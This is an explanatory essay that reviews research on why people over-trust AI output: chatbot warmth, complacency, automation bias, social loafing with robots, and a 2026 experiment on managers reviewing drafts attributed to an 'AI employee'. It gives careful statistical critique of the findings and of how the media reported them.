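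People may also accept false information from a machine regardless of how it looks. In the two experiments in *Do not fear your robot overlords*, participants watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement with misleading details. The researchers told them that the statement had been prepared by a robot, which looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. The robot's appearance did not affect how much the false details misled participants, even when the researchers drew attention to how much participants trusted it. Someone who finds a humanlike robot unsettling may still believe what it writes.

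### Warm chatbots and wrong answers

Language models can seem human even without a face because they ask follow-up questions, express sympathy and write fluently. They sound just as confident when they are wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) identifies this humanlike language as the most fundamental characteristic of the models that can lead people to rely on them too much.

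*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether a warmer manner makes the problem worse. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and plausible but wrong for the other three. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths, the chatbot named either the Champawat tigress, which was correct, or the Anopheles mosquito.

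Half of the experiment's design concerned the chatbot's tone. The neutral chatbot only answered the question, while the warm one also began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and offered to explore the topic further. The researchers produced the warm answers by rewriting the neutral ones, so the facts stayed the same. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use another AI system, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

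When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to choose its answer if it was warm (p = 0.030). Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds of agreement (log-odds effect 0.72), which would raise a 50% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer to about 67%.

However, warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy on the same questions (p = 0.347). The two results are compatible because each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer might have chosen another wrong one. Persuading that person to agree would not have added a mistake. In an office, a reviewer who rejects a wrong figure has at least noticed a problem, even without knowing the right figure, so agreement may be the more relevant measure for oversight.

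Warmth may not increase agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. When the chatbot was right, the estimated effect of warmth on agreement was almost as large, at 0.66, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). With all answers combined, the estimate was smaller and also not significant (p = 0.077). Perhaps warmth makes people a little more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which helps them when it is right and hurts them when it is wrong. The neutral chatbot was also rated fairly warm, averaging 4.78 out of 7 compared with 5.66 for the warm version, so the experiment may understate the difference between a friendly manner and an impersonal one.

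Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Their habits mattered far more. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, although Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the task, so the task may have affected it. If a warm tone weakened oversight in this experiment, it seems to have changed the conclusions people reached rather than how much they checked. A manager who tracked only how often staff opened the source documents would miss such an effect.

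### A friend's voice and a department's voice

The largest differences come from an experiment with community health workers, known as ASHAs, in rural Rajasthan, India. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) showed 61 ASHAs screenshots of advice from four chatbots, which gave the same medical content in different voices. For example, when asked about the tuberculosis vaccine BCG, a neutral chatbot said that babies should have it at birth. Another said that 84% of ASHAs in the area gave it at birth. The third, ASHA-Friend-Bot, attributed the advice to Radhika, a fellow ASHA who worked nearby, and the fourth cited health department guidelines.

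Each worker saw four pieces of advice and said whether she would follow each. Half of the advice was wrong. Some questions were routine, with a clear answer in the official protocol. Others involved a conflict, such as what to do when a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects.

| Chatbot's voice | Wrong advice accepted, routine questions | Wrong advice accepted, harder questions | Correct advice accepted, routine questions | Correct advice accepted, harder questions |
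|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 55.6% | 53.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| What most local ASHAs do | 57.1% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 71.4% |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 90.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| Health department | 9.1% | 7.1% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

These percentages are based on small numbers. They work out at 34 out of 36 pieces of wrong advice accepted from the friend, 18 out of 33 from the neutral chatbot and 2 out of 25 from the department. Even so, the acceptance rates for the friend and the department each differed significantly from the rate for the neutral chatbot.

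When advice came in the department's voice, workers accepted about nine in ten pieces of correct advice, so they were telling good advice from bad, not just becoming more sceptical of everything. When it came in the friend's voice, they barely told the two apart, and on routine questions they accepted wrong advice more often than correct advice. One worker said of a friendly message on a familiar subject, "I didn't stop to think. It was just a quick yes." Another said that when advice came in the official style, "I slowed down and compared."

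This can't all be attributed to friendliness, because ASHA-Friend-Bot also reported what a local colleague had said or done. An unsure worker might sensibly give that some weight as evidence, although here it was invented for the experiment. An equally friendly chatbot that cited nobody might have misled fewer people. The workers were also looking at screenshots and saying what they would do, with no patient in front of them.

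The department's voice may have helped for a similar reason. The researchers drew the questions from the government's training curriculum, so a trained ASHA could compare wrong advice that claimed to come from official guidelines with the guidelines she had learned. Several workers said the official style reminded them of their training. An official voice might offer much less protection on a subject the training had never covered, because the worker would have nothing to compare the advice with and might defer to the authority.

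Still, the workers preferred the friendly chatbot. In side-by-side comparisons, they chose ASHA-Friend-Bot 53 times out of 61 and the department's chatbot 11 times out of 61. One worker said she had stopped asking about her mistakes after a supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues over a typing error. She thought she would learn more quickly from a chatbot that did not judge her. A health service that picked the most popular chatbot would be picking the one whose wrong advice workers were most likely to follow, but dropping the friendly voice to reduce errors might lead them to ask fewer questions. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest changing the voice to suit the situation.

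## Why people check less when a partner has already done the work

A manager who signs off a budget with a wrong figure may have believed that ALEX-3 doesn't make that kind of mistake. Or the manager may have had doubts but felt that catching errors was partly ALEX-3's job.

Psychologists have studied complacency and social loafing as separate problems. Complacency means checking a system less than its real error rate warrants, usually because the system has seemed reliable. Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone.

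### When an extra check is worth the effort

Suppose a reviewer has read a document once and is deciding whether to spend a few more minutes on it. In a simple model, the extra check is worthwhile to the reviewer if

p × d × L × s > c

Here *p* is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the document still contains an error, and *d* is how much the extra check raises the chance of catching it. *L* is the loss if the error gets through, *s* is the share of that loss the reviewer feels is theirs, and *c* is the time and tedium of the check.

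Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.05, *d* is 0.5, *L* is $1,000 and *c* is $12. A reviewer who feels 60% of the loss (*s* = 0.6) values the check at 0.05 × 0.5 × $1,000 × 0.6 = $15, which is more than *c*, so they do it. If *s* falls to 0.4, the value drops to $10 and the reviewer stops checking, even though their opinion of the system hasn't changed. A fall in *p* can have the same result. The check is worth more to the firm than to the reviewer because the firm bears the whole loss.

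| Situation | Real error rate | Reviewer's *p* | Reviewer's *s* | Value to reviewer | Value to firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 | $15 | $25 |
| Reviewer feels less responsible | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | $10 | $25 |
| Reviewer overrates the system | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.6 | $9 | $25 |
| System really improves | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.6 | $6 | $10 |

When the check costs $12, the reviewer skips it in every row but the first. In the bottom row, skipping it benefits the firm, because the check would cost more than it saves. In the two middle rows, the firm loses a check worth $25. One of these cases is loafing and the other is complacency, though an outside observer would see the same behavior in both.

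A role label could lead people to check ALEX-3's work less by making ALEX-3 seem competent, or by making people feel less responsible for its errors. But they may not feel less responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people took somewhat more responsibility when they worked beside an AI than beside another human.

Other researchers have built two similar but more elaborate models, neither of which assumes that workers are lazy. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes a rational worker who weighs the effort of verifying an AI's output against the chance of getting the task right. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that, in its model, workers who believe errors are rarer spend less time checking. It predicts that encouraging too much trust will make work faster but worse.

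People's own accounts fit the model fairly well. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry and when the system had had a run of successes. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some chose to check less, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, in one case after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. The model therefore describes the pressures on reviewers better than it describes their thinking.

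### Complacency and automation bias

Research on complacency began with conventional automation, such as aircraft cockpit systems. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people caught fewer of an automated system's errors when they also had other tasks than when monitoring was their only job. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that later research found the same pattern in experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone did not eliminate it.

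The review also covers automation bias, which takes two forms. People make errors of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, as when a manager approves ALEX-3's wrong total. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a manager overlooks a duplicate invoice because ALEX-3's memo doesn't mention it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, since both depend on where people direct their attention. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

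*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, says that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, perhaps because the machine's output is hard to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but adds that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

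A missed error does not prove that a reviewer was complacent, because someone who sensibly checks one routine invoice in ten will miss most of the errors in the other nine.

### Loafing, with people and with machines

In early experiments on social loafing, people pulled less hard on a rope and clapped more quietly in a group than they did alone. Later work found that people loaf more when nobody can identify individual contributions, when a coworker performs well, and when everyone's contribution is much the same. The last two conditions apply when a person reviews a good AI system's work. Having the reviewer sign the approval form helps with the first, because it shows who did the review, but it doesn't show how thorough the review was.

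The psychologist Dietlind Cymek's experiment in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) shows how much this visibility can matter. People monitored an automated chemical plant, either alone or with another person. Those who shared the job and did not expect feedback on their own performance cross-checked the automation less than solo workers did and found 25% fewer of its failures. Even together, these pairs did no better than one person working alone. When people expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as solo workers, and the pairs did better. Feedback makes neither the automation nor the partner more likely to err, so the result points to *s* rather than *p*.

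In that experiment, people loafed when working with other people, and the evidence that they loaf when working with machines is weaker. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* found that people with a general tendency to loaf also tended to put in less effort alongside a software assistant, but this doesn't show that the assistant caused the loafing. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with an AI agent. Participants in one of the two roles reported less loafing when the interface put the agent at a "Roundtable" than when it was peripheral or in a breakout. Treating the AI more like a member of the group may therefore reduce self-reported loafing in some settings.

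*Social Loafing with Robots* (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020) tested whether loafing would show up in people's performance. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls of specified colours, once individually and once with a human or robot partner. In the team version, which was based on a 1996 experiment by Nass and colleagues, both partners put their bags in one box and expected a joint evaluation. People filled as many bags, and made as few mistakes, with a partner as without one, but they reported the least effort when they worked jointly with the robot. The researchers suggested that their performance measures may not have been sensitive enough, or that the team setting was not salient. The task also involved no checking, so the study doesn't show what happens when a person has to find mistakes in work the robot has already done.

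### The robot that missed five defects

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) studied that situation in an experiment. The 42 student participants searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images stayed blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board participants uncovered and how long they took.

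Everyone first watched a Panda robot arm that appeared to photograph circuit boards with a webcam. The 22 people in the solo group then inspected boards by themselves while Panda worked on a different set. The 20 people in the team group received boards with red marks around the defects Panda had supposedly found. The researchers asked them to find anything Panda had missed and remove any wrong marks, to get the best result for the team. Their screens also showed a photograph of Panda and the heading "Double-Check", while the solo group's heading was "Quality Control". Panda did not inspect any boards, and the researchers had placed the marks themselves.

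The images came in four blocks, each with 24 defects. Panda marked every defect in the first three blocks but only 19 in the last, or 94.8% overall. The main comparison was how many of the five missed defects people found. People working alone found 4.23 on average (85%), while people working after Panda found 3.30 (66%) and so missed more than twice as many.

Yet the team group did not obviously try less hard. In both groups, people uncovered around 90% of each board on average, and their search time fell from about 19 seconds per image to about 11 as they got used to the task. Over the first three blocks, the groups did not differ significantly in the area they uncovered (p = 0.395) or the time they spent searching (p = 0.708), and their average search times remained similar in the fourth. Both groups also said they had put in a lot of effort, had done a very good job and felt responsible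 for the task.

Cymek and colleagues think the team group kept up the routine of searching but gave less attention to what they uncovered. They compare this to pilots who look at the display of the autopilot's mode but don't notice that the mode is wrong. In the model's terms, the team group put in the full effort of checking, *c*, but got a smaller gain in detection, *d*.

Something similar may happen with software. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily recognised that the code was faulty when the defect made the checks fail visibly, but when the checks passed anyway, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others had misread the evidence in front of them.

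The statistical evidence for the circuit-board result is not very strong. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. With around 20 people in each group, the true difference could be much smaller or larger than one defect in five.

### Was it the team or the marks?

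Even if the difference is real, being in a team may not have caused it. Unlike the solo group, the team group saw Panda's marks, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the word "team" or the feeling of having a partner.

The marks gave people good reason to trust Panda. By the end of the third block they had seen it mark 72 defects and, as far as they could tell, miss none. If it had been missing one defect in 25, the chance of a perfect run would have been 0.96^72, or about 5%, so a participant could reasonably conclude that Panda missed fewer than that. In the fourth block it missed five out of 24, or 21%. The real error rate had changed and *p* did not yet reflect it, which could just as easily happen with an anonymous inspection program.

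Another possible explanation, separate from trust and motivation, is that the team group rarely had an unmarked defect to find. People searching for tumours in mammograms or knives in luggage tend to miss them more often when they are rare. The solo group saw a defective board in about one of every four images, while the team group went through 240 images with no unmarked defects. This may have made the team group worse at noticing them, which would explain how they could search for as long as the solo group but see less.

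If people had loafed because they felt the job was partly Panda's, they should have reported feeling less responsible for it, and they didn't. That is some evidence against a fall in *s*, although one question put to 42 people could easily miss a modest change.

The groups may also have differed from the start. Participants signed up for either a "Human–robot-collaboration study" or a "Visual-inspection study", and the first may have attracted people who were keener on robots. The researchers also didn't measure whether the team group felt like a team. They acknowledge that it may not have felt much like one, since a partition hid the robot and participants never communicated with it.

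The experiment gives moderate evidence that people catch fewer errors when they check after a reliable machine, but very little evidence about what happens when an organisation calls the machine a teammate. Testing the effect of that label requires showing everyone the same output with the same errors, as in experiments that vary only the stated author.

### When both inspectors are human

If having a partner were enough to make people loaf, people should also loaf when two of them inspect the same images. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this with simulated mammograms. Participants looked for the letter E hidden in visual noise and had to ignore the similar letter F. A coloured frame put them under mild time pressure. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

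In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector did not see the first one's marks. Inspectors in pairs searched as much of each image as solo inspectors, for about as long, and found at least as many targets, so they did not loaf. Combining two inspectors' results raised detection from 40% of the targets to 71%, slightly more than the roughly 64% that two independent solo inspectors would find between them.

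The second experiment, with 57 people, was nonblinded. Second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner, but the researchers had scripted them, much like Panda's. The marks were all correct for three blocks, but the fourth block had none, which left nine targets to find.

| Nonblinded experiment | Working alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 |
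| Targets found in the last block, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 |
| False alarms in the whole experiment | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors did. This difference alone does not show social loafing, which is defined by comparison with people working alone. Second inspectors did not differ significantly from solo workers in time, area searched or targets found. Much of the gap between first and second inspectors arose because first inspectors, who knew that somebody would see their marks, tended to take longer than solo workers (p = 0.072). Second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms than either of the other groups, perhaps because they needed more evidence before adding a mark to a partner's apparently excellent work.

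Anyone who reviews an AI's draft is like a second inspector who can see the first inspector's verdict. These results are fairly reassuring about such reviewers, but earlier ones are less so. In 2022, Cymek and Manzey had people check the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw a highly reliable partner's verdicts checked substantially less themselves and did not put the saved effort into the other tasks. A 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs is closer to office work, because participants checked a document for errors. They spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had checked it first, but not when that person was less reliable.

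Cymek suggests that people may have loafed in 2022 and not in 2024 because the workload was heavier in 2022, which would fit the classic finding that complacency is worse when people are doing several tasks at once. The rarity of targets may also have contributed. In the mammogram task, only one image in ten contained a target, so solo inspectors got little more practice at finding them than second inspectors did. In the circuit-board task, the differences in practice and detection were both much larger. But the two tasks also differed in other ways, and nobody has tested the practice explanation directly.

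### Attitudes to AI and the errors people catch

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment in this area, which varied several parts of the model at once. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", which the researchers had actually chosen, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. Only the last seven tables were scored, and four of those had a wrong figure.

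Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected the AI's figure, so finding an error meant more work. They caught a smaller share of the wrong figures, which should concern a firm that worries mainly about missed errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer (68%, against 66% for the others).

Offering a bonus made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of workers, an average of seven or eight pence per worker on top of £1.95 for the task. The researchers also think people may already have been doing their best. Other kinds of incentive have had an effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with checking an AI when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

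The researchers tried to influence *p* by making the AI's first three figures either all right or all wrong. This did not affect how people handled the remaining figures, which is hard to explain if people quickly adjust their checking to a system's record. Three examples may have been too few, since the circuit-board experiment used 72 correct marks. Or people may have had firm opinions about AI before they started.

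Some evidence supports this last possibility. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably were more likely than sceptics to accept wrong figures, and were less accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. This result comes from the 1,230 people who took the survey, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes it to 2,784.

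The researchers did not assign people their attitudes, so sceptics may have caught more errors because they were more careful in general. The AI was also wrong more than half the time, which favours anyone inclined to doubt it. In an invented example, a sceptic catches 75% of errors but wrongly rejects 20% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 65% and wrongly rejects 12%. If four in seven figures are wrong, the sceptic is right 77% of the time and the enthusiast 75%. If only one in twenty is wrong, the sceptic is right 80% of the time and the enthusiast 87%, although the sceptic still catches more of the errors.

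A label that makes staff more favourable to AI might lead them to miss more of its errors, but Beck and colleagues did not try to change anyone's attitude, so their study did not test this.

How often workers caught an error also depended very much on its kind. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand emissions reporting rules to spot. They spent about as long on the tables they got wrong as on those they got right.

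## Do reviewers catch fewer errors when the author is called an AI employee?

Wiles and colleagues gave 813 managers identical documents containing errors. On average, managers who read that an AI employee had drafted the documents caught about as many errors as managers who read that they themselves had used an AI tool.

The result was different for the minority of managers whose own organisations already listed AI agents on their org charts. In this group, those who read about the AI employee caught fewer errors, asked more often for a second review and felt less accountable for the documents than those who read about the tool.

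Unlike the participants in the circuit-board experiment, the managers all reviewed the same unmarked material. Any difference between the groups must come from chance or from what the managers read about the author.

### Who took part and what they did

In January 2026, Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance, most of them in the United States. All worked in the private sector and reviewed budgets, job descriptions or similar documents at least once a quarter. About 31% said their leadership presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company had AI agents on its "org and/or work charts".

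That last question is broad. A company that draws ALEX-3 under a manager's name would count, but so might one whose diagram of the invoice process includes a box for software. The managers who answered yes also differed from those who answered no in other ways. They were more likely to work for firms with over 10,000 employees (31% against 17%) and to say that their organisation framed AI as a teammate (51% against 24%). But they were also more likely to say that it framed AI as a tool (76% against 56%), and twice as likely to say that it discouraged the use of AI (18% against 9%). Large firms may well have several policies at once. Some managers may also tend to say yes to survey questions, which would matter because the main finding rests on this one yes-or-no question.

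About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and the researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 813, 261 read about the AI tool, 274 about ALEX-3 and 278 about Alex, the human employee. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and HR managers reviewed job descriptions. They could highlight text, flag errors and leave comments.

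The managers then had two chances to ask for someone else to review the documents. The first request didn't affect their reward, and 97% of the tool group made it. On the second, managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, but lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who didn't ask kept the tickets they had. Wiles and colleagues use the second request as their main measure of escalation, because almost everyone asks for a review when their reward isn't at stake.

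Finally, each manager divided 100 points of accountability for the documents, mainly among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system.

### The average effect was close to zero

The tool group's average F1 was 0.481, and the AI employee group's was 0.003 lower. That difference had a standard error of 0.019, which is how much it would typically vary from sample to sample. The true average effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03. A fall of 0.04 would be about 8% of the tool group's score, so the experiment rules out a large average effect but not a modest one.

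Recall was also only 0.003 lower than the tool group's 0.411. Requests for a costly second review were 2 percentage points higher (standard error 4). Managers assigned 1.5 points less accountability to themselves (standard error 2.7) and 3.1 points more to the AI system (standard error 1.7). The increase for the AI system is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

Some managers missed or forgot who had supposedly drafted the documents. When the researchers asked afterwards, about 76% of the tool group and 89% of the AI employee group answered correctly. Inattention would weaken any effect of the label, but it can't explain a result this close to zero. If only three-quarters of managers had noticed the label, an average fall of 0.003 would mean a fall of 0.004 among those who noticed.

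The description changed some attitudes, though apparently not how managers checked the AI's budgets. About 58% of the tool group said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, and reading about ALEX-3 raised that share by 11 points.

Wiles and colleagues argue that managers take an AI's role as an employee seriously only where formal structures make it credible, and that the label is empty in an organisation that uses AI only as a personal aid. Most of the managers in the experiment came from organisations without AI agents on the organisation chart, so an effect confined to the other managers would barely show up in the average.

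### What changed where AI was already on the chart

Among managers with AI agents on their organization chart, those who read about ALEX-3, the AI "employee", scored 0.069 lower on F1 than those who read about the AI tool. The tool group averaged 0.44, so this is a drop of about 16%. Half of the tool group asked for a costly second review, and the "employee" description raised that share by 22 percentage points.

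| Outcome | All managers: effect of "AI employee" (standard error) | AI on the chart: tool group's average | AI on the chart: effect of "AI employee" | Gap between the effects with and without AI on the chart (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.003 (0.019) | 0.44 | −0.069 | −0.084 (0.039) |
| Recall | −0.003 (0.020) | 0.37 | −0.071 | −0.086 (0.039) |
| Asked for a costly second review | +2 points (4) | 50% | +22 points | +25 points (9) |
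| Own accountability | −1.5 points (2.7) | 51 | −9 points | −10 points (5) |
| The AI's accountability | +3.1 points (1.7) | 19 | +8 points | +7 points (4) |

The last column shows the difference between the two kinds of organisation. On F1, for example, the "employee" description raised the score by 0.015 where AI was not on the chart and lowered it by 0.069 where it was, a difference of 0.084. The published standard errors suggest a standard error of roughly 0.034 for the 0.069 fall, so the true effect in organisations with AI on the chart could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to a fall of about 0.14.

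Both groups missed most of the errors, with recall at 0.37 and about 0.30. After a 9-point fall, managers still assigned about 42 points of responsibility to themselves, compared with about 27 to the AI system, ALEX-3.

### Trust in the AI or a sense that it isn't my job

In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares the change to naming a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, she says, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually believe Steve had made it. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that people in one manager's organisation already talk this way about an AI agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, they ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

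A manager might check ALEX-3's work less because they expect fewer errors (a lower *p* in the simple model of checking) or because they feel less of the loss is theirs (a lower *s*). Wiles told HCAMag that managers tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee, which would lower *p*. But she puts more weight on *s*, the feeling that "it's already not my job."

The escalation result supports her view, as does the shift in accountability. These managers asked for another review more often, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought ALEX-3 rarely made mistakes. Their confidence in signing off the documents did not change significantly, so there is no clear sign that they asked because they had become more doubtful.

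The tickets could be a less troubling explanation for the extra review requests. The average manager caught fewer than half of the errors, so for most managers the tickets rewarded asking for a review. Those who had skimmed ALEX-3's drafts may have known they had and asked for a review to get the reward. Wiles and colleagues also measured whether managers escalated when their own recall was low and declined when it was high. In chart organisations, the "employee" description improved this match by about 17 points. This means that many of the extra requests were sensible, but it doesn't prove that managers knew how well they had done, because when most people should escalate, anything that makes them escalate more will improve the match.

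None of these measures shows how hard managers looked for errors. Krass describes the result as a 16% fall in "monitoring intensity", but the fall was in F1, a measure of how accurately managers found errors. The managers may have searched for just as long and noticed less, as people did in the circuit-board experiment, or they may have read less carefully.

### Comparing ALEX-3 with Alex

If managers check any subordinate's work less than their own, the effect would have little to do with AI. The human version of the experiment tests this, because Alex's introduction was nearly the same as ALEX-3's.

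Across all managers, F1 scores were nearly the same for Alex, ALEX-3 and the tool. In chart organisations, managers who read about Alex scored 0.052 higher than the tool group, while those who read about ALEX-3 scored 0.069 lower. Compared with the tool group, requests for a costly second review were 14 points lower for Alex and 22 points higher for ALEX-3. The word "employee" alone therefore doesn't seem to make managers check less.

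The clearest reversal was in accountability. Managers took about 7 points more accountability for ALEX-3's work than for Alex's in organisations that did not list AI on the organisation chart, but about 15 points less in organisations that did. Managers in the first group seem to have treated ALEX-3's work as their own responsibility, while those in the second seem to have been more willing to treat ALEX-3 as responsible for it.

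But the size of the reversal depends on the statistical model. The figures of 7 and 15 come from combining two models. One lets the effect of ALEX-3 differ between the two kinds of organisation, and the other lets the effect of Alex differ. In their formal comparison, Wiles and colleagues assume that Alex's effect is the same in both. Under that assumption, managers take about 4 points more accountability for ALEX-3 than for Alex where AI is not on the chart, and 6 points less where it is. The reversal remains, but it is less than half as large.

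They make that assumption because a company's use of AI agents shouldn't change how its managers treat a human subordinate. But compared with the tool group, managers who read about Alex took 6 points less accountability in organisations without AI on the chart and 6 points more in organisations with it. This 12-point difference is larger than the 10-point difference for ALEX-3, and in the opposite direction. With groups this small, chance is a more likely explanation than managers who work with AI agents feeling more protective of human staff. If so, the estimates for ALEX-3 deserve the same caution.

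The accountability question also worked differently for Alex. No AI was involved, so managers in that group gave the AI system no points and had to assign the points it would otherwise have received elsewhere. Many went to "my team", which presumably includes Alex. A fall in the manager's own share can therefore mean different things in the two groups.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

The subgroup is small. If 23% of the 813 managers had AI agents on a chart, as in the original survey, there were about 187 of them, or about 60 in each version of the experiment. The F1 results cover only 713 managers, which would leave about 55 in each version. The main comparison, between the AI employee and the tool, therefore probably includes about 110 people.

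The evidence is also stronger for some outcomes than for others. If "employee" had the same effect in both kinds of organisation, a gap as large as the one for escalation would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. The figure is about 3% for F1 and 6% to 8% for the two accountability results, so those two are significant only at the 10% level. Wiles and colleagues report five main outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would appear significant by chance. A simple and rather strict correction for this multiplies each probability by five. The escalation result then stays below the usual 5% threshold, at 2%, while F1 rises to about 16%. The best-supported finding is therefore that managers asked for more help, and the evidence that they caught fewer errors is weaker.

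The public registration doesn't show whether the researchers had planned to split the managers in this way. Bedard (2026) registered the experiment as *AI Framing and Review Behavior* on 6 January, three days before it began. The entry lists the outcomes and says that the researchers would balance the groups by profession, by how often managers reviewed other people's work and by how often they used AI at work. It doesn't mention organisational charts. The main outcomes include escalation, confidence and preferences about governance, but not accountability. The detailed analysis plan is not public and may cover both organisational charts and accountability. Ragnar Heil, a blogger who has read a later version of the paper by Wiles and colleagues, writes that the split was not the primary one they had registered.

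A split that researchers choose after seeing the data is weaker evidence, because a sample can be divided in many ways and some will show a difference by chance. Wiles and colleagues also tried splitting the sample by daily use of AI, by whether people worked in the technology industry and by whether their firm had more than 1,000 employees. None of these splits produced the same pattern across all the outcomes, which supports the chart explanation.

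Firm size did matter for accountability, though. In smaller firms, the "employee" description shifted about 6 points of accountability away from the manager and 6 towards the AI, while in larger firms it shifted very little. These differences by firm size pass the same 10% threshold as those between organisations with and without AI on the chart. Size can't explain the chart result, because organisations with AI on the chart tend to be larger. But a researcher who had started with firm size could have reached quite a different conclusion about accountability from the same data.

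Even if the subgroup effect is real, the chart may not be its cause. The researchers randomly assigned the descriptions, but not which organisations put AI agents on their charts. A company that does so may also have better software, busier managers or staff who are used to approving AI output. Any of these could make its managers respond differently to ALEX-3, in which case removing the agents from the chart would not change their responses.

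The descriptions also differed in more than the word "employee". The employee version gave ALEX-3 a name, tenure and a reporting line, and said it had drafted the budget alone, whereas the tool version said "you used an AI tool". Managers could reasonably feel more accountable for a document they wrote with a tool than for one they only approved, so part of the 9-point fall could be a reasonable response to the different situations. To isolate the effect of the word, researchers could say in both versions that ALEX-3 joined the team six months ago and drafted the budget, and call it "an AI tool" in one and "an AI employee" in the other.

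Every manager was given the same extra details, so the details alone can't explain why only managers whose companies list AI agents on the organisation chart caught fewer errors. Those managers may have found the details easier to believe. The other managers had to imagine an AI agent on a chart, and may have kept thinking of ALEX-3 as software.

### How a subgroup result became a general claim

Reports of the experiment give the fall in errors caught as 16%, 17% or 18%. The 16% in the March 2026 paper is the fall in F1, a score that also reflects false alarms. The same paper's figures imply that recall, the share of errors caught, fell by about 19% (0.071 out of 0.37). Heil reports that the later version by Wiles and colleagues gives 17%. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarizes a *Harvard Business Review* article by some of the same researchers, gives 18%.

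The differences between these percentages hardly matter because the estimate is so uncertain, but which managers they describe matters much more. BCG attributes the 18% to "a study of more than 1,200 managers" and doesn't mention the subgroup. That many managers took the survey, but only 813 contributed to the experiment's results, and among them the average fall in F1 was 0.6%, which was not statistically significant.

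Krass and HCAMag both explain that the effect appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI on an organisation chart. Much of the other coverage leaves this out. In *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, an article for *Fortune*, Rogelberg (2026) writes that managers in the AI employee group found fewer errors, as if this were true of all of them. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who include the researchers, write in a short summary that humanising AI "can" reduce review quality, without saying where it did.

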